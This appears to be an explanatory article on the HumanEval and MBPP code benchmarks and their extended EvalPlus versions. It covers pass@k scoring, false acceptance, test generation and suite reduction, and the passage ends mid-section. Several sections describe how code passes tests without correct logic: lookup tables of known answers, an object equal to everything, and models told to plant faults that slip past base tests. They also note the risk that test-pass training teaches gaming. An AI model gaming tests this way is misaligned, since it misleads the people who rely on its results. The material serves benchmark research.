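# HumanEval+ and MBPP+: why code benchmarks added tests, and what wrong code still passes

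## HumanEval, MBPP and scoring by unit tests

HumanEval and MBPP are two sets of short Python programming tasks, each asking for a single function, that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes code. A scoring program runs the model's function on a few inputs and compares each output with the expected one. Each comparison is a unit test, and the task counts as solved if the function passes all of them. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ keep the same kind of task but add many more tests, because functions with wrong logic could pass the original ones.

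OpenAI released HumanEval in July 2021 along with Codex, a language model trained on public code from GitHub. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe both. MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, came from a Google team a month later, in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). The extended versions are the work of the EvalPlus project, which began with Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*

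HumanEval no longer separates the strongest models. In their 2026 preprint *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues call it "effectively saturated" and note that frontier release notes now largely omit it. Researchers still use HumanEval and MBPP to evaluate smaller models and test training methods. *Seed-Coder* (2025) used both to compare open base models, and *daVinci-LLM* (2026), *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) all include them in their evaluations.

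### What a task contains

A HumanEval prompt consists of a function signature (the line that names the function and its arguments) and a docstring, which is a description in plain English, usually with a few worked examples. Here is one of the tasks that Chen and colleagues print, condensed:

```python
def solution(lst):
    """Add up the odd numbers in even positions.
    Example: solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) gives 12
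    """
    # the model writes this part

# hidden tests, absent from the prompt:
# assert solution(some list) == expected sum
```

Python counts positions from zero, so the even positions of the example list hold 5 and 7, and the answer is 12. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, had a 0.17 chance of passing this task's tests with a single answer. Its chance was 0.9 on an easier task, returning a list with every element increased by one, and 0.005 on a harder one, writing the inverse of a function that scrambles a string in groups of three letters.

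The examples in the docstring are visible tests, which the model can read while it writes code. The assertions that decide the score are hidden tests in the sense that the prompt leaves them out, but they are public. OpenAI's (2022) copy of the dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, with about 300,000 downloads listed in September 2026, contains the prompt, the tests and a correct answer, called the reference solution, for every task.

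OpenAI's team wrote all the tasks by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, which already contained solutions to existing problem collections. Chen and colleagues mention more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site.

MBPP tasks are plainer. Each has a one-sentence description, a reference solution and three assertions, as in this one (with the sentence reworded):

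```python
# Delete a given character's first and last occurrence in a string.
assert remove_Occ("hello", "l") == "heo"
assert remove_Occ("abcda", "a") == "bcd"
assert remove_Occ("PHP", "P") == "H"
```

In the Google team's setup, the prompt includes all three assertions. They specify the function's name and the order of its arguments, which the model needs. They are also the only tests used to score the code, so the prompt contains every test the code has to pass.

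HumanEval has 164 tasks. Chen and colleagues report an average of 7.7 tests per task, while Liu and colleagues report 9.6, with a median of 7 and a range from 1 to 105. Four tasks, including one that adds two numbers, raise the second average because their test code compares the model's function with the reference solution on more than 100 random inputs. Without these four, the average falls to 7.3 and the maximum to 26. MBPP has 974 tasks with three tests each. Crowd workers wrote the tasks, and the Google team checked 426 of them by hand. The tests that came with each benchmark are its base tests, and the extended tests are the base tests plus those that EvalPlus added.

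### Why tests replaced text similarity

Before these benchmarks, researchers mostly scored generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. The usual measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. BLEU can give wrong code a high score and correct code a low one. If the reference solution for the list task above is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, changing the plus to a minus leaves the text nearly identical but makes the function wrong for every non-empty list. A solution written as `return list(map(lambda x: x + 1, l))` does the same job as the reference but shares little of its text.

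Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for the HumanEval answers of their largest Codex model and plotted the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately for four randomly chosen tasks. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. BLEU also tracked correctness poorly in the MBPP paper's experiments. Chen and colleagues also favor unit tests because programmers themselves judge code by running tests on it, and many projects accept new code only once its tests pass.

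In that experiment, failing a test proves that a program differs from the reference solution on at least one input, but passing every test shows only that the two agree on the inputs tested. Liu and colleagues say they would ideally prove each program correct for every possible input, but that building a verifier for arbitrary problems is too hard, so they use tests instead.

### How pass@k turns test results into a score

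A language model usually samples its output, so the same prompt can give different programs on different attempts. A score therefore has to come with the number of attempts allowed. The standard measure, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled solutions passes all tests.

The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k programs per task and see whether any of them passes. This works but is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of programs, n, count the c that pass, and compute for each task

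pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The denominator counts every possible selection of k programs from the n. The numerator counts the selections made up entirely of failures. Their ratio is the chance that a random selection of k contains no passing program, and one minus that is the chance that it contains at least one. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

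If 3 of the 10 programs sampled for a task pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For pass@2, C(7, 2) = 21 of the C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs contain only failures, so the value is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. If the benchmark had just one other task, and none of its samples passed, the overall pass@2 would be about 0.27.

Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the observed pass rate, is biased. Suppose a model's programs pass half the time, so the true pass@2 is 0.75, and we draw only two programs. Neither passes a quarter of the time, one passes half the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The biased estimate is 0, 0.75 and 1 in these three cases, which averages to 0.625. The formula above gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages to the true value of 0.75.

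Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per task and values of k up to 100. Codex's score rose sharply with k, from 28.8% of HumanEval tasks solved with one sample per task to about 70% with 100. They point out that pass@k describes a situation in which an oracle that knows the tests picks the best of the k programs. Someone who accepts a single suggestion from a coding assistant has no such oracle, so pass@1 is closer to their experience. Many papers report greedy pass@1, which is the share of tasks solved when the model gives one deterministic answer per task. On HumanEval, one task more or less then changes the score by 0.6 percentage points.

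### False acceptance and false rejection

Scoring by unit tests can go wrong in two ways. Incorrect code can pass every test, which raises the score (false acceptance), and code that meets the task as described can fail a test, which lowers the score (false rejection).

Wrong answers that pass and right answers that fail can offset each other in the score. Suppose a model gives one answer to each of 100 tasks and gets 70 right. If 8 of its 30 wrong answers pass the tests and 3 of its 70 right answers fail, the measured score is 75, which is only 5 points too high even though 11 verdicts are wrong.

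False acceptance also affects the score more as k grows, because pass@k needs only one accepted program. Suppose a model draws 10 samples for a task it cannot solve, and the tests accept one wrong program. The true pass@k is zero for every k, but the measured pass@1 is 0.1 and the measured pass@5 is 0.5.

False rejection often results from ambiguous wording in the task. In the first example above, someone who counts positions from one would take "even positions" to mean those of 8 and 1, and would answer 1 where the test expects 12. The worked example in that task makes the meaning clear, but not every task has an example for every doubtful case. Liu and colleagues warn that vague descriptions can make capable models look incapable, and Chen and colleagues met the same difficulty when they collected more problems for training. Occasionally the cause is a shortage of memory on the machine,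 which can make correct programs fail, according to the instructions for OpenAI's scoring program, *human-eval*.

Amrollahi and colleagues describe the code that passes a test suite as a strict superset of the correct code. It includes every correct program, plus the wrong ones that satisfy the tests. I would add that this holds only where the tests agree with the task, because tests that don't can reject correct programs.

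A solution must pass every test, so adding a test can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse. Extra tests can therefore remove false acceptances, but they can also introduce false rejections if a new test checks for the wrong behavior. Either effect lowers the score, so a lower score on an extended suite does not by itself establish that the new tests are better.

### Three ways to pass without correct logic

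In the most innocent case, the code contains a mistake that no test exposes. In each of the three assertions for `remove_Occ`, the character occurs exactly twice, so a function that deletes every occurrence passes all three, although the task is to remove only the first and last. Given "banana" and "a", it would return "bnn" instead of "bnan". The MBPP paper uses this task as an example of the problem, and estimates that about 12% of what it counted as solutions would fail tougher tests.

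*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which predates EvalPlus, reports a manual check of 50 HumanEval tasks that one of DeepMind's models had solved. DeepMind's researchers read one passing solution for each task and judged 30% of them incorrect. The sample is small, and the model had one billion parameters and up to 200 attempts at each task, which gave wrong code many chances to pass. The figure should therefore not be applied to a strong model's first answer, but it suggests that false acceptance is not rare.

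A model can also pass by fitting its code to tests it knows. Another MBPP task asks whether a number is a Woodall number, meaning one of the form n × 2^n − 1. Its assertions expect True for 383 and False for 254 and 200. A function that returns True only for 383 passes, but it is wrong about 7, 23 and every other Woodall number. The MBPP paper reports a model answer that hard-coded the result in this way, using the assertions in its prompt. Hidden tests prevent this unless the model saw them during training. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that training models to maximise test passes could teach them to produce code that passes tests rather than correct code, though they present this as a risk and did not measure it.

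A program can interfere with scoring without knowing the expected answers. In Python, a programmer can define what "equal" means for a new type of object. If a function returns an object defined as equal to everything, it will pass any assertion of the form `f(x) == y`. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI ran model-written code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, to stop it from altering the host machine, persisting on it or sending data out. The sandbox does not stop a program from passing tests it should fail.

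EvalPlus was a response to honest mistakes in code. Liu and colleagues call the problem "insufficient testing", meaning that benchmarks have fewer than ten tests per task on average, and most of those tests are too simple to include the unusual inputs that expose faulty logic. They built an automatic generator of test inputs, which gave HumanEval+ about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval; MBPP+ has about 35 times as many as MBPP. For `remove_Occ`, adding one string with three occurrences of the character would catch the function that deletes them all, but not the object that is equal to everything.

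## How incorrect code passes a small test suite

Liu and colleagues illustrate insufficient testing with an answer that ChatGPT gave to HumanEval task 58. The task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's code, condensed and lightly rewritten, works like this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
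    return list(set(shared))
```

A Python set holds each value once and has no defined order. The function uses sets to find the common elements and then sorts them, so `shared` is the right answer after the third line. But the last line converts `shared` to a set and back to a list before it returns the result, which discards the order.

The function still passes the base tests. It returns [2, 3] for [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], and [2, 3, 4] for [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4]. If one of the lists is empty, the answer is also empty, so order doesn't matter. HumanEval+ includes a test in which both lists are [6, 8, 1], and the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

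### Why small numbers come out in order

Python stores a set's elements in a table of numbered slots. To place an element, it computes a number called a hash from it, divides the hash by the number of slots, and first tries the slot whose number is the remainder. To list the elements, it reads the slots from first to last. These rules are in the source code for Python's sets, which Raymond Hettinger wrote and maintains.

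A small positive integer is its own hash, and a small set has eight slots, as josh.r (2019) explained on Python's issue tracker to a user who thought sets sorted their contents. The numbers 2 and 3 therefore go into slots 2 and 3 and come out as [2, 3]. But 8 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 8, so it goes into slot 0, ahead of 1 in slot 1 and 6 in slot 6, and the set comes out as [8, 1, 6].

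Numbers from 0 to 7 therefore always come out sorted, and the answers in the tests above contain only those numbers. An example in the task's docstring has the answer [1, 5, 653], which includes a larger number, but it doesn't expose the fault either. Dividing 653 by 8 leaves a remainder of 5, and the number 5 already occupies slot 5. Hettinger's rule for such collisions sends 653 to slot 6, so it still comes after 5.

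Making the lists longer can hide the fault again. When a fifth element goes into a set, Python moves everything to a table with 32 slots, in which all numbers up to 31 come out in order. If both lists are [6, 8, 1, 2, 3], ChatGPT's function returns [1, 2, 3, 6, 8], which is correct. Adding longer lists of small numbers to the base tests would therefore not have exposed this mistake. The order of a set isn't guaranteed, and josh.r warns that other versions of Python could order the same elements differently, so a test that catches the function on one version might miss it on another.

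The mistake is also easy to overlook when reading the code, because the function does sort the list. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models can recognize wrong programs of this kind, which they call counterfeits. They sampled programs from open models and, for HumanEval, kept the wrong ones that passed at least 10% of the EvalPlus tests. Most had an error in the algorithm or its implementation, handled a detail of the description incorrectly or left it out, or failed on a special case. One program was supposed to check that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket, but it only compared the number of each, so it would accept "><", where the closing bracket comes first. GPT-3.5 classified that program as correct.

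When half the programs were correct and half were counterfeits, GPT-3.5 and two open models classified about 60% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They mistook wrong code for correct code more often than the reverse. GPT-4 classified about 80% correctly. Newer models may well do better, but these results are a reason not to replace tests with a model's judgment of the code.

### The chance that every test misses a fault

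Suppose a fault makes a program give wrong answers on a share e of all inputs. A randomly drawn input misses the fault with probability 1 − e. If a tester draws k inputs independently, the probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − e)^k

Amrollahi and colleagues use this formula to argue that a rare fault can go undetected even with many tests. The table applies it to each benchmark's average number of tests per task. For MBPP+, that average is about 105, which is 35 times the three tests in MBPP.

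| Share of inputs affected | MBPP, 3 tests | HumanEval, 9.6 tests | MBPP+, about 105 tests | HumanEval+, 764 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 36% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 97% | 91% | 35% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 99.97% | 99.9% | 99% | 93% |

Going from 9.6 to 764 tests greatly raises the chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of inputs, but raises it very little for one that affects 0.01%. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes roughly 3/e tests, where e is the fraction of inputs affected. That is 300 tests for the more common fault and 30,000 for the rarer one.

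The averages also obscure how much the number of tests varies between tasks. Half the tasks in HumanEval+ have more than 980 tests, but at least one has only 12, according to Liu and colleagues. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, 12 random tests would miss it 89% of the time.

Real tests are not random draws, so these figures show only how the chance changes with the number of tests, not what it is for any actual benchmark. The share e also depends on which inputs one considers. In task 58, suppose the two lists have exactly two elements in common, both whole numbers from 0 to 9. There are 45 such pairs, and Hettinger's rules put 13 of them in the wrong order, so e is 29% and three random tests would all miss the fault 36% of the time. If the numbers only go up to 7, e is zero, so no number of tests will find the fault.

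Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of Java's standard binary search, which computed the midpoint between two positions by adding them and dividing by two. In a large enough array, the sum exceeded the largest number the variable could hold, and the result was wrong. The mistake went unnoticed for nearly a decade because nobody tested it on arrays that large.

Hand-picked tests can also work better than random ones. A random draw would rarely produce an empty list, but programmers know that empty lists often cause trouble and include them deliberately. HumanEval covers such edge cases unevenly. Many of its test functions contain a comment introducing edge cases "easy to work out by hand", but in the copy on Hugging Face, the only line under that comment in tasks 70, 79, 81 and 83 is `assert True`, which every program passes.

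The tests are also not independent. Several may check nearly the same thing, as the base tests of task 58 do by using small numbers, and most of the inputs that EvalPlus added are small variations on earlier ones. A suite of 764 related tests can therefore miss more errors than 764 independently drawn tests would.

### Passing every known test with a lookup table

The formula fails completely if someone writes the program to fit the tests. Here is a toy task with three known tests:

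```python
# Task: return the sum of the digits of n.
# Tests: 7 gives 7, 42 gives 6, 305 gives 8.

def digit_sum(n):
    answers = {7: 7, 42: 6, 305: 8}
    return answers.get(n, 0)
```

The function looks up the input in a table of known answers and returns 0 for anything else. It passes all three tests but is wrong for almost every other number. With e close to 100%, the formula gives it almost no chance of passing three random tests, but it passes these three because its author knew them beforehand.

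Adding tests doesn't help catch a lookup table if its author knows the new tests too, since a table with 764 entries is no harder to write than one with three. A single test the author hasn't seen, such as n = 19, would expose the function. The hard-coded answer to the Woodall-number task was a lookup table with one entry.

Code can pass the base tests of some real tasks by listing the expected answers. HumanEval task 83 asks how many n-digit numbers start or end with 1, and its base tests cover only n = 1 to 5, so a lookup table with five entries passes.

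An even simpler program ignores its input and always returns the same output. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* describes a rule against this in CodeContests, the collection of contest problems DeepMind made for AlphaCode. DeepMind kept an evaluation problem only if it had at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different correct outputs, so a program that always prints "YES" fails at least one test. The rule does not stop a program that looks up its answers in a table with more entries.

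Amrollahi and colleagues point out that for any input a test suite leaves out, there is a program that is wrong on that input and right on all others. A function that takes one 64-bit whole number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so a suite always leaves some out. That doesn't mean anyone would write such a program. A lookup table of expected outputs is easy to recognize, and a more realistic concern is a program that looks normal but fails only on inputs the tests don't cover.

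### Asking models for faults that the base tests miss

In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write such programs. Their method is a form of mutation testing, in which programmers put a small fault in a correct program and check whether any test fails. The altered copy is called a mutant, and a mutant that passes may indicate a gap in the tests.

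For each of 164 HumanEval tasks and 378 MBPP tasks, each model received the description, the reference solution and the base tests. It was told to write code with a subtle, realistic logic error, so that the code would pass every base test but give wrong results on other valid inputs. The prompt also prohibited arbitrary "magic numbers", which discourages lookup tables. Each model had one attempt per task and could not run its code, so it had to work out the test results by reasoning.

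Kiele and colleagues counted a mutant as a verified fault if it passed all the base tests but failed at least one of the extended tests. They then repeated the experiment with a prompt that left out the base tests. The table shows the share of tasks for which each model produced a verified fault.

| Model | HumanEval, tests shown | HumanEval, tests not shown | MBPP, tests shown | MBPP, tests not shown |
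|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.8% | 12.2% | 79.1% | 23.0% |
| GPT 5.1 Codex Mini | 81.1% | 11.6% | 73.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 20.7% | 72.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.5% | 17.1% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 31.7% | 5.5% | 38.9% | 9.5% |

The study's abstract gives results only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, whose rates were 87.7% on HumanEval (144 of 164 tasks, which rounds to 87.8%) and 79.1% on MBPP. Every model did much better when it could see the tests, which raised the average across the five models from 13% to 63% on HumanEval and from 22% to 64% on MBPP. Without the tests, most mutants ran normally but failed a base test.

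For comparison, the team used mutmut, a tool that alters programs by fixed rules, such as swapping True and False or changing a number. Verified faults made up 4.4% of its 2,841 mutants for HumanEval and 5.7% of its 3,427 for MBPP. Mutmut makes many mutants per task, while each model made one, so these percentages are a fair measure of how many of the tool's mutants are useful, but they don't show for how many tasks it found a gap.

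The typical verified fault caused failures on roughly 10% to 30% of the extended tests, about the same whether or not the model had seen the base tests. By the formula above, a fault that affects 20% of inputs would get past 9.6 random tests only about 12% of the time. Seeing the base tests let the models place faults this common on inputs those tests didn't cover.

### Mutants that also passed the extended tests

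Gemini 3.1 Pro's mutants also passed the extended tests in 9 of 164 cases for HumanEval (5.5%) and 56 of 378 for MBPP (14.8%). Of its mutants that had passed the base tests, the extended tests caught 94% for HumanEval and 84% for MBPP. Across all five models, 15% of the HumanEval mutants and 22% of the MBPP mutants passed all the tests.

A mutant that passes every test may not be faulty. If `n` is a whole number, changing `n <= 9` to `n < 10` doesn't change the program's behavior. No test can catch such a mutant, called an equivalent mutant, because it gives the right answer on every input. There is no general procedure for deciding whether two programs are equivalent. Kiele and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 5% to 20% of generated mutants are equivalent to the original program.

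One member of the team therefore read all 65 surviving mutants from Gemini 3.1 Pro and judged 9 of them equivalent. One differed only cosmetically, five computed the same results in another way, and three gave wrong results only for inputs that the task excludes. HumanEval task 84, for instance, limits its input to whole numbers from 0 to 10,000, so an error on a larger number doesn't count.

The reader classed 49 of the remaining mutants as real faults that the extended tests had missed, 7 for HumanEval and 42 for MBPP. The other seven mutants were ambiguous because the task descriptions didn't specify the right answer. One task, for example, is to merge three dictionaries (tables that pair keys with values), but the description doesn't specify which value to keep if two dictionaries share a key.

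It can be hard to tell a real fault from an ambiguous one. HumanEval task 18 asks how often one string occurs in another. Kiele and colleagues count one mutant for this task as a real fault because no test searches for an empty string, but the task arguably leaves that case open. Only one person did the sorting, so the figure of 49 is best treated as approximate. Even if a third of these cases were ambiguous, more than 30 real faults would have passed the extended tests.

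In a further experiment, the models could make up to two more attempts, with feedback showing how their previous mutant had failed or that it had passed every test. With the base tests in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced verified faults for 161 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, and for 163 with a more structured prompt. On MBPP it reached 366 of 378. So for nearly every task in both benchmarks, a current model can write within three attempts a wrong program that passes the base tests but fails the extended ones.

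These rates come from models that were given the reference solution and told to write wrong code that passes the tests. In ordinary use, a model's mistakes aren't designed to pass the tests, and many of them fail immediately, so these rates don't measure how often the tests would accept wrong code there.

### Early estimates from code that models wrote in earnest

To find out how often honest but incorrect attempts pass the tests, someone has to check accepted programs another way. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers extended their manual check of HumanEval solutions to 50 problems each from APPS, an older collection of programming problems, and from two versions of CodeContests.

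| Collection | Tests per problem | Attempts per problem | Accepted programs judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% |
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% |

With 50 programs per row, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44% for HumanEval and from about 46% to 72% for APPS. The drop from 62% to 4% in CodeContests is far too big to be chance. DeepMind's researchers both generated more tests and removed problems that still had too few, so the figures don't separate the two effects.

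APPS had nearly three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval but twice the rate of false acceptance. One reason is that an average can hide problems with very few tests, and tests can resemble one another, as the AlphaCode paper points out. Another is the number of attempts, which was 10,000 for APPS and 200 for HumanEval.

The share of passing programs that are wrong also depends on how strong the model is. Suppose a test suite accepts 5% of wrong programs. If a model gets 5% of its programs right, the suite will accept 5 correct and 4.75 wrong programs per hundred, so about half of those that pass are wrong. If a model gets 90% right, the same suite will accept 90 correct and 0.5 wrong programs per hundred, so less than 1% of those that pass are wrong. Estimating how much a weak suite inflates a current model's score therefore requires running stronger tests on that model's own answers.

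## How EvalPlus generates and checks extra tests

A test needs an input and its correct output. EvalPlus gets the output by running the reference solution, so its generator only has to produce inputs. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write a small number of inputs for each HumanEval task, then used simple rules to turn these into up to a thousand more.

### Seed inputs from ChatGPT

EvalPlus gave ChatGPT three prompts for each task, each containing the reference solution, a random sample of inputs from the base tests, and an instruction to write more inputs in the same format. Slides from the conference talk by Liu and colleagues show requests for corner cases, difficult inputs and complex inputs. The prompts produced about 30 inputs per task, called seeds, which form a starting pool together with the base test inputs.

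A language model is useful here because some tasks only accept inputs with a particular structure, such as palindromes. ChatGPT can write "racecar", whereas a random seven-letter string has a 1 in 17,576 chance of being a palindrome, because its last three letters must mirror its first three. ChatGPT can also use the reference solution to work out what format the function expects and which cases the code handles separately. But HumanEval+ has about 125,000 tests, and Liu and colleagues considered ChatGPT too slow and too expensive to write that many.

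### Altering inputs by data type

EvalPlus produces the remaining test inputs by type-aware mutation, which makes a small change to a value based on its data type. Unlike mutation testing, which introduces faults into the program, this method changes only the input.

| Type of value | Possible changes |
|---|---|
| Whole or decimal number | Add 1 or subtract 1 |
| True or False | Choose one of the two at random |
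| String | Remove a part, repeat a part, or replace a part with an altered version |
| List | Remove or repeat an item, insert an altered copy of an item, or replace an item with an altered version |
| Tuple or set | Convert to a list, alter the list, and convert it back |
| Dictionary | Remove an entry, alter the value of an entry, or add an entry with an altered key and value |

The rules apply at every level of a nested value. To alter an item in a list of lists of numbers, for example, EvalPlus alters an inner list, perhaps by adding 1 to one of its numbers. The data types stay the same, so a function that takes a list of numbers never receives a list of words.

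The generator repeatedly picks a random input from the pool, alters it, and checks whether the result is valid. Valid inputs are added to the pool and can be picked again. Liu and colleagues set a target of 1,000 new inputs per task and a limit of one hour.

EvalPlus also collects pieces of data from earlier inputs and reuses them in new ones. This helps when a task's inputs must meet requirements beyond having the right data type. If a function takes a string of compass directions, removing a letter from "north" gives "noth", which is still a string but no longer a direction. Inserting "south" from another input gives a string that the function can handle.

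### From a seed to a failing test

ChatGPT's wrong answer to task 58, which sorts the common elements of two lists and then loses the order, fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1]. Here is one way the rules could produce that test from a made-up seed in which both lists are [6, 7, 1]:

| Step | Input | ChatGPT's function | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | [6, 7, 1] and [6, 7, 1] | [1, 6, 7] | [1, 6, 7] |
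| Add 1 to the 7 in the first list | [6, 8, 1] and [6, 7, 1] | [1, 6] | [1, 6] |
| Add 1 to the 7 in the second list | [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [8, 1, 6] | [1, 6, 8] |
| Repeat the 8 in the first list | [6, 8, 1, 8] and [6, 8, 1] | [8, 1, 6] | [1, 6, 8] |

The first change does not expose the bug, because 8 is then in only one of the lists. But the altered input is valid and stays in the pool, so a second change to it can produce the failing test. If the generator always started from the original seeds, it would need to make both changes at once.

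The third change produces another failing test, but the test exposes the same fault. Many of the tests in HumanEval+ are probably redundant in this way, which is why Liu and colleagues also looked for a smaller suite that would catch nearly as much wrong code.

### Input contracts

Small changes can easily produce inputs that a task was never meant to cover. For 83 of the 164 tasks, Liu and colleagues therefore wrote an input contract by hand. This is a set of assertions that state which inputs the function must handle, such as `assert n > 0`. Here is a made-up example:

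```python
def average(numbers):
    assert len(numbers) > 0      # the input contract
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

Removing the only item from [4] leaves an empty list. Without the assertion, this function would divide by zero and crash, while another programmer's version might return 0. If the task description doesn't mention empty lists, neither version is wrong, but a test with an empty list would reject one of them. EvalPlus therefore discards the input and keeps it out of the pool, so that later changes don't start from an invalid input.

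Contracts therefore protect against correct code being rejected. Liu and colleagues note that contracts could also go in the prompt, next to the task description, to specify the expected inputs. The other 81 tasks have no hand-written contract. The mutation rules guarantee that their inputs have the right data types, but a task can have further requirements that nobody wrote as assertions.

If a contract is too strict, EvalPlus never tests some inputs that the task allows. It isn't always clear which inputs those are. The string rules can produce an empty string, but no test for task 18 searches for one, a gap that Kiele and colleagues found. This may be chance, or a validity check may have removed such inputs.

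*VeriScale* (2026) uses the same combination of seeds, mutation and validity checks in evaluations where models write formal specifications as well as code. Its generator also sorts inputs by whether they meet the task's precondition, but keeps the invalid ones because a good specification should reject them.

### The size of HumanEval+

HumanEval+ has between 12 and 1,100 tests per task, with a mean of 764.1 and a median of 982.5. (The mean is listed as 774.8 in one of the paper's captions, but as 764.1 in both the text and the table of suite sizes.) The mean is well below the median because some tasks have far fewer tests than the target of 1,000. A task could have a small suite because it accepts few distinct inputs or because its generator ran out of time, but Liu and colleagues don't say which reason applies to which task.

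### Comparing outputs with the reference solution

EvalPlus scores an answer using differential testing. It runs the model's function and the reference solution on the same inputs and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ on any input, the answer fails.

The EvalPlus dataset stores the original inputs, the added inputs and the reference solution separately. The scoring program runs the reference solution to compute the expected outputs before it scores any answers. Correcting a mistake in a reference solution therefore corrects every expected output that the mistake affected.

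The outputs normally have to match exactly, except for decimal numbers. Computers round these, so two correct calculations can give slightly different results. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004 rather than 0.3. Liu and colleagues accept an absolute difference of up to one millionth, unless HumanEval specifies another tolerance for the task.

An answer can also fail by taking too long. The original HumanEval allowed three seconds by default for all the tests of a task together, which makes little sense for a suite of a thousand tests. Liu and colleagues instead gave each test its own limit:

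time limit = max(200 milliseconds, 4 × the reference solution's run time)

The model's function has a time limit of 200 milliseconds if the reference solution takes 1 millisecond, and 400 milliseconds if it takes 100. The later version of the software on GitHub raises the default minimum limit from 200 milliseconds to one second.

Code can therefore fail HumanEval+ because it is too slow, even if its output would be correct. Liu and colleagues give the example of tasks based on Fibonacci-like sequences, in which each number is the sum of earlier ones. A function that recomputes all the earlier numbers at every step gives the right answer for small inputs, but its run time grows very quickly. Whether that counts as incorrect depends on what one wants to measure, though a user would probably object to a function that takes minutes to return the 50th number.

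EvalPlus warns that a slow or overloaded computer can make scores vary, because answers that time out or run out of memory count as failures. An example run in its instructions shows GPT-4 at 76.8% on HumanEval+, while the paper reports 76.2%, a difference of one task out of 164. The instructions don't give the cause, but a difference this small would not be a good reason to rank one model above another.

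### Reducing the suite by greedy set cover

Running hundreds of tests on every answer takes time, especially with 200 samples per task, so Liu and colleagues built a smaller suite called HumanEval+-mini. It has an average of 16.1 tests per task (median 13, range 5 to 110) and is about 47 times smaller than the full suite.

Choosing which tests to keep starts with a list of requirements for the suite, such as having at least one test that catches a particular wrong program. The goal is to find the fewest tests that together satisfy every requirement the full suite satisfies. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

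*A Concept Analysis Inspired Greedy Algorithm for Test Suite Minimization* (Tallam and Gupta, 2005) explains a simple shortcut. The method picks the test that satisfies the most requirements, crosses those requirements off the list, and repeats until none is left. It is called greedy because it always takes the largest immediate gain and never reverses a choice.

Take a function that should return the largest number in a list, and three faulty versions of it. Version A starts with 0 as its largest number so far, so it returns 0 if every number in the list is negative. Version B skips the last number, and version C skips the first. Catching each version is one requirement, and there are four tests to choose from:

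| Test input | Correct output | Catches A | Catches B | Catches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 3 | no | no | yes |
| [1, 2, 3] | 3 | no | yes | no |
| [-1, -2, -3] | -1 | yes | no | yes |
| [-3, -1, -2] | -1 | yes | no | no |

The greedy method picks [-1, -2, -3] first because that test catches two versions. Only version B is left, so the method then picks [1, 2, 3] and stops. These two tests catch the same three faults as the original four.

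A reduced suite can miss a mistake that isn't on the list of requirements used to choose its tests. Suppose a model writes a function that returns the larger of the first and last numbers. It passes both of the remaining tests and [3, 1, 2], but it fails [-3, -1, -2], where it returns -2 instead of -1. Only the full suite catches this mistake.

The greedy method doesn't always find the smallest suite either. Tallam and Gupta give an example with five tests and six requirements. One test satisfies three requirements, so the greedy method picks it first. It then needs three more tests for the other requirements, but those three satisfy all six on their own, so the first test was unnecessary. Tallam and Gupta avoid this by removing redundant tests and requirements before making any greedy choice, which gives the optimal three tests in this example. For a benchmark, an unnecessary test adds a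 little running time but doesn't make the score less accurate.

### Which tests catch real mistakes

Liu and colleagues tried three requirements for the reduced test suite. The first was branch coverage, meaning that the reduced suite had to execute every branch the full suite executes. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a condition. The second was to catch the same mutants of the reference solution, which are copies with small deliberate changes. The third was to catch the same wrong answers from language models. When they scored a model, they left its own answers out of the third requirement, because a new model's answers wouldn't be available in advance.

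The table shows GPT-4's greedy pass@1 with each suite, and the last column converts the percentages into numbers of tasks. All the suites include the base tests. GPT-4's answers passed the base tests on 145 of the 164 tasks and the full suite on 125, so the full suite rejected 20 answers that the base tests had accepted.

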